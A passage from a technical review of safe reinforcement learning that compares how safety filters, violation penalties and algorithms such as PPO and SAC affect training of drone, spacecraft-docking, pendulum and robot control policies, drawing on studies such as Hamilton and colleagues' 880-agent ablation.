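| Learned / learned | 0.22 | 19.55 | 7.23 / 8.94 min |
| Learned / rules | 0.006 | 19.98 | 6.58 / 7.60 min |
| *Identical drones* | | | |
| Rules / rules | 0.53 | 19.42 | 5.05 / 5.05 min |
| Learned / learned | 0.30 | 19.79 | 7.42 / 7.54 min |
| Learned / rules | 0.14 | 19.90 | 5.46 / 5.02 min |

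Two separately trained policies learned to share the airspace fairly well. They had fewer near mid-air collisions than two rule-based fleets, but their flights were much longer. Combining one learned policy with one rule-based policy was safest, probably because fixed rules are predictable, whereas a second learned policy keeps changing its behaviour during training. Sharifi and colleagues call this combination less efficient because it earned less reward than two learned policies, but its missions were shorter.

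They also conclude that the learned policies favour the company with stronger drones, whose missions were 1.7 minutes shorter. This is weak evidence of bias because speed alone could explain the whole gap. At top speed, the route would take the stronger drones about 3.8 minutes and the weaker ones 5.7. In a more informative test with identical drones, the company with the learned policy took 0.4 minutes longer than its rule-based competitor.

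Even two learned policies had a near mid-air collision about once every three to five episodes, so adding a safety filter would be useful. But Layered Safe MARL's cooperative filter needs both drones' intended actions as input, and assumes that the other drone will carry out its half of the correction. Choi and colleagues also describe a version that plans for the worst an uncooperative neighbour could do. It requires much larger distances between drones, because a drone can't reduce its closing speed by braking if its neighbour accelerates toward it just as hard.

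## What safety enforcement does to learning: an experiment with 880 agents

Many of the controllers described so far learned with a safety filter running, but each team had its own task, filter and settings, so it is hard to tell how the filter affected learning. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) varied these factors separately in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents (their term for the learned policies) in 88 set-ups. The ten agents in each set-up differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. They then tested each agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

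### Tasks, filters and ways to train

In the pendulum task, the agent has to keep a pendulum within 1 radian (57 degrees) of upright for 200 time steps. The highest possible return is 1,000.

In two docking tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another. It has to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. To prevent a collision, the filter enforces a speed limit that tightens on the way in:

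speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205 × distance

The limit is about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres. A violation is a time step spent over the limit.

The four filters combine two ways of checking a command with two ways of overriding it. An explicit filter has a formula for the safe set, while an implicit one simulates a backup controller to see whether that controller could keep the system safe. When a command fails the check, the filter either switches to the backup controller or makes the smallest correction that passes.

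The pendulum had only an implicit switching filter, which simulated up to 100 steps of the backup controller.

Hamilton and colleagues trained agents in five ways:

- with no filter and no safety penalty
- with no filter, but with a penalty for each violation (docking only)
- with a filter and no penalty
- with a filter and a penalty for each intervention
- with a filter and no penalty, recording the filter's corrected action as if the agent had chosen it

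The experiment used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from actions its current policy has just taken. SAC is off-policy, meaning it also learns from stored older experience.

### Agents that fail without their filter

The clearest failures came from PPO agents in the two-dimensional docking task with the implicit switching filter. Violations are averages per test.

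| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Return, on / off | Violations, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 1.7 / −22.1 | 144 |
| No filter, violation penalty | 91% | 93% | 2.2 / 2.1 | 1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 2.0 / −22.4 | 148 |
| Filter, intervention penalty | 73% | 46% | 1.8 / −18.0 | 148 |
| Filter, corrected actions | 2% | 0% | −1.4 / −27.1 | 90 |

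Agents that trained with the filter and no penalty docked in 92% of tests with the filter on. The filter overrode their actions in 137 of the 483 steps in an average test. With the filter off, they docked in 34% of tests and were speeding for 148 of 176 steps.

The average return of PPO agents that learned from corrected actions dropped sharply on the pendulum too, from 851 with the filter to 307 without it. The return fell because, without the filter, the pendulum left its permitted range after an average of 65 steps.

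Hamilton and colleagues describe this as dependence on the filter. They conclude that training with a filter always carries this risk, although an agent's random seed partly determines whether it becomes dependent.

However, agents that had never trained with a filter also did far better with one, docking in 73% of tests instead of 27% (first row of the table). They can't have learned to rely on the filter. They had never learned the speed limit, and the same may be true of many agents that trained with the filter and no penalty.

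Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of dependence in *CBF-RL*. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested each version in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier filter or barrier penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and barrier penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

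When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with no barrier protection. This is probably because the task reward already included a small penalty for collisions, so the unprotected policy could learn from its crashes. The filter prevented the crashes from which the other policy could have learned to avoid collisions.

Adding a penalty for unsafe proposals almost removed the dependence. Yang and colleagues also used this combination to train a Unitree G1 humanoid, which then walked around obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

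### The reward did most of the teaching

Docking agents with a violation penalty but no filter learned to obey the speed limit very well. PPO agents with neither broke the limit for 126 to 175 steps per test, depending on the group, while those with only the penalty broke it for about one step on average. Their success rates were also higher, rising from 20–47% to 68–93% in two dimensions and from 23–28% to 79–89% in three.

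The agents learned very little about the limit from the filter alone. PPO agents trained with a filter but no penalty still broke the limit for 90 to 155 steps per test when the filter was off. Hamilton and colleagues therefore conclude that a good reward function matters more for training than safe exploration. They found that training with the violation penalty and no filter was the most effective of the five methods. If the agent has to stay safe during training, they recommend a filter with an intervention penalty.

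The ranges above give a rough idea of how much chance affects the results. Each range covers four groups of agents, one from each filter's set of experiments, all trained without a filter. Unless the groups differed in a way the paper doesn't describe, the spread from 68% to 93% is due to chance. So a difference of 10 or 20 points in success between two filters is weak evidence that one is better.

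### Which filter left the best policy behind?

The next table covers PPO agents that trained with a filter and an intervention penalty. Each cell gives their success rate and average violations per test with the filter off.

| Filter in training | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, switching | 89% / 1.2 | 93% / 1.0 |
| Implicit, switching | 46% / 148 | 92% / 1.2 |
| Explicit, smallest correction | 80% / 153 | 89% / 6.0 |
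| Implicit, smallest correction | 77% / 156 | 0% / 78 |

Only the explicit switching filter produced agents that obeyed the limit in both tasks. The differences in violations are too large to dismiss as chance. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that a switching filter waits until the last moment, so the agent sees more varied situations, while a smallest-correction filter acts earlier and restricts exploration. Cao and colleagues found the opposite when they compared hard switching with AutoSafe. Choi and colleagues reduced the harm to exploration by introducing their filter gradually.

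The size of the penalty may be another explanation. An agent lost only 0.001 points for each intervention, but at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit. An agent that needed correcting at every step of a full 1,000-step episode would lose 1 point, the same amount it gained by docking.

The larger penalty could still apply during filtered training if the filter let the spacecraft drift slightly over the limit. The returns suggest that the explicit switching filter allowed this. In two dimensions, agents trained with that filter and without a penalty averaged 242 interventions per test and a return of −22.5 with the filter on. If every intervention coincided with a step just over the limit, the penalties would total 242 × 0.101 = 24.4 points. Approaching and docking earned about 2 points, so the expected return would be about −22.4, very close to the observed −22.5.

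The implicit switching filter seems to have kept the spacecraft under the limit in two dimensions, since its agents averaged 137 interventions and still had a return of 2.0. In three dimensions the return was −33.3, so the spacecraft must have exceeded the limit. Agents trained with this filter and the penalty remained dependent on the filter in two dimensions but not in three.

This pattern suggests that the agents learned to manage by themselves more because of a strong penalty than because of the type of filter. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

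In the three-dimensional tests, the implicit smallest-correction filter also malfunctioned or was far too strict. It intervened at nearly every step. With the filter on, three groups of agents that had trained in different ways had the same average return to four decimal places, so their commands apparently made no difference, an extreme case of action aliasing. Agents that docked in 80% of tests without a filter docked in only 3% with this one. Its results are weak evidence about smallest-correction filters in general.

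### PPO, SAC and corrected actions

Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO gained more from training with a filter than SAC did. They argue that PPO builds on what its current policy does, so steering that policy toward success helps it learn. SAC explores actions it hasn't tried, and the filter prevents it from observing what the unsafe ones would do.

The evidence for this difference is weak. Both algorithms solved the pendulum task without a filter, so adding one could improve little. In two-dimensional docking, no group of SAC agents succeeded in more than 6% of tests, with or without a filter. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that the reward values were chosen for PPO, which helps explain why SAC struggled.

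In one experiment by Oh and colleagues, SAC controlled a simulated car that had to circle quickly inside a walled area. It earned a higher return with their implicit switching filter than without it. However, they kept the filter on in testing, so they didn't measure what that policy could do alone.

PPO agents trained on the filter's corrected actions docked in at most 3% of tests. The filter's average correction ranged from about 5 to 19. Thruster commands can only be between −1 and 1, so the agents were proposing commands far outside the possible range.

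The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic on the executed action, because that action produced the outcome. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) write that an off-policy algorithm can learn from either the proposed or the executed action, but an on-policy algorithm has to record the action it proposed.

PPO's update assumes that the recorded action came from the agent's own policy, and makes that action less likely if the outcome was worse than average. Suppose the agent proposes full thrust, the filter brakes instead, and the outcome is still worse than average. If the software records braking as the agent's choice, the update can push the policy even further away from braking. This may be how the proposals grew so large.

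### When the filter stays on

Dependence matters less if the filter always stays on. In two-dimensional docking, PPO agents trained with either smallest-correction filter and no penalty docked in 96% of tests with that filter on. They took about 330 steps, close to the roughly 310 a spacecraft needs when flying exactly at the speed limit. Unfiltered agents trained with a violation penalty took about 700 to 770 steps and succeeded less often. However, the dependent agents' returns suggest that the filter let them slightly exceed the speed limit for much of the trip.

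Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept dependence on the filter because they assume it will run in flight. They trained a Crazyflie drone with a filter that plans several steps ahead, and subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the square of each correction. The drone followed its path more smoothly and accurately than one whose filter was added only after training. The policy trained without the filter kept pushing against the constraints, and its interactions with the filter made its tracking worse.

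Newer systems treat the policy and filter as a pair. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward and relies on the policy adapting to the filter's interventions.

Depending on the filter makes sense if it is reliable and always available. But if a drone's obstacle sensor fails, a policy that depends on the filter may be worse at avoiding obstacles than one that learned without it. A designer who wants the policy as a second layer of protection has to test it with the filter off.

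### Unfair comparisons

Hamilton and colleagues designed their experiment partly in response to problems they had found in earlier research on safe reinforcement learning. When they tried to replicate published results with the original source code, they found three ways in which the comparisons favoured the safe method:

- The safe method started from an easier range of situations than the ordinary one.
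- The ordinary method had to continue after a failure that would be unrecoverable in reality, such as a crash. It therefore had to learn how to recover as well as how to do the task.
- The researchers tuned the settings of the safe method but left the ordinary method at its defaults.

Once Hamilton and colleagues accounted for these differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. They also criticise papers that report a single training run, since researchers can pick a run in which their method happened to do well. They recommend at least five random seeds.

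This is a serious charge, but the paper doesn't name the studies or give the replicated results. Readers therefore can't tell how many studies had these problems or how large the original improvements were.

The pendulum results show how a safe method's advantage can disappear in a fair test. Earlier research had used this task to show the benefits of safe methods, but Hamilton and colleagues gave every agent the same starting range and ended the episode at the first violation, so no agent had to learn to swing a fallen pendulum back up. When tested without the filter, agents trained with ordinary PPO averaged a return of 987, and those trained with a filter and penalty averaged 988. For SAC, the figures were 983 and 984. The filter could still be useful on a physical pendulum, because these scores don't count violations during training.

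Later studies meet this standard to varying degrees. In their main comparison, Oh and colleagues used five seeds and trained every method for the same number of steps. Yang and colleagues tested their navigation policies in 1,000 environments but appear to have trained only one policy of each kind. Testing in more environments doesn't show whether another training run would give the same result. Hamilton and colleagues' own comparison of PPO and SAC was also unequal, because the reward suited PPO.

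### When removing the filter made things worse

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, May 2026) provides evidence in favour of filters. Its policies choose both a control command and how long to hold it before the next update. The aim is to keep the system stable with as few updates as possible, which saves computation and communication.

The filter predicts the system's tilt at the next update. If the tilt would be too large, the filter applies a standard stabilising controller and schedules the next update as soon as possible. The table gives the average time between updates (higher is better). The results are for DQN, an off-policy algorithm, with three seeds per task. The last column shows Lagrangian training, which penalises the same predicted danger but never overrides the policy.

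| Task | Filter and penalty | Neither | Lagrangian penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s | 0.304 s |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s | 0.149 s |
| Flat (two-dimensional) quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s | 0.188 s |

Removing the filter and its penalty shortened the interval on all three tasks. The cart also strayed about twice as far from its target, and the quadrotor about three times as far.

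This conflicts with the 2022 results less than it appears to, because Haroon and colleagues removed the filter and the penalty together, while the best unfiltered agents in the 2022 study still had a violation penalty. PPO agents in that study with neither a filter nor a penalty also did worse than agents trained with an explicit switching filter and a penalty.

The real disagreement is about using a penalty alone, which worked very well for docking but here gave shorter intervals than the filter and penalty together. The quadrotor also spent 35% of time steps beyond the tilt limit.

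Differences between the tasks explain part of this. Haroon and colleagues' policies had to hold a system near one resting position, and their backup controller steers toward that same position, so an intervention helps with the task. In docking, the agent earns reward for getting closer, but the filter limits how fast it can approach.

The penalties also differed greatly. Haroon and colleagues subtracted 100 points for each intervention, while their policies could otherwise earn at most 10 points per step on the pendulum and 18 on the other two tasks. On average, their trained policies needed the filter in at most 2% of decisions. For the docking agents, the total penalty for 1,000 interventions equaled the reward for one successful docking.

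The measure also matters because time between updates rewards a policy for waiting as long as it safely can, and a filter that catches bad decisions makes long waits less risky during training. This measure doesn't show whether the policy could stay safe without the filter. Haroon and colleagues did not test their filter-trained policies with the filter off, so their results neither confirm nor rule out that the policies depend on it.

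The learning algorithm also made a difference. Contrary to what the 2022 study would suggest, PPO did badly on Haroon and colleagues' pendulum, with a best average interval of about 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.397 for DQN. The researchers think off-policy methods learn more easily from rare, large penalties because they can reuse stored examples.

With SAC on a more realistic three-dimensional quadrotor, removing the filter and penalty barely changed the interval, from 0.302 to 0.310 seconds, but the quadrotor tilted about twice as much. Lagrangian training achieved 0.312 seconds with no violations, so on this task a penalty alone worked about as well as the filter. These results come from a single seed.
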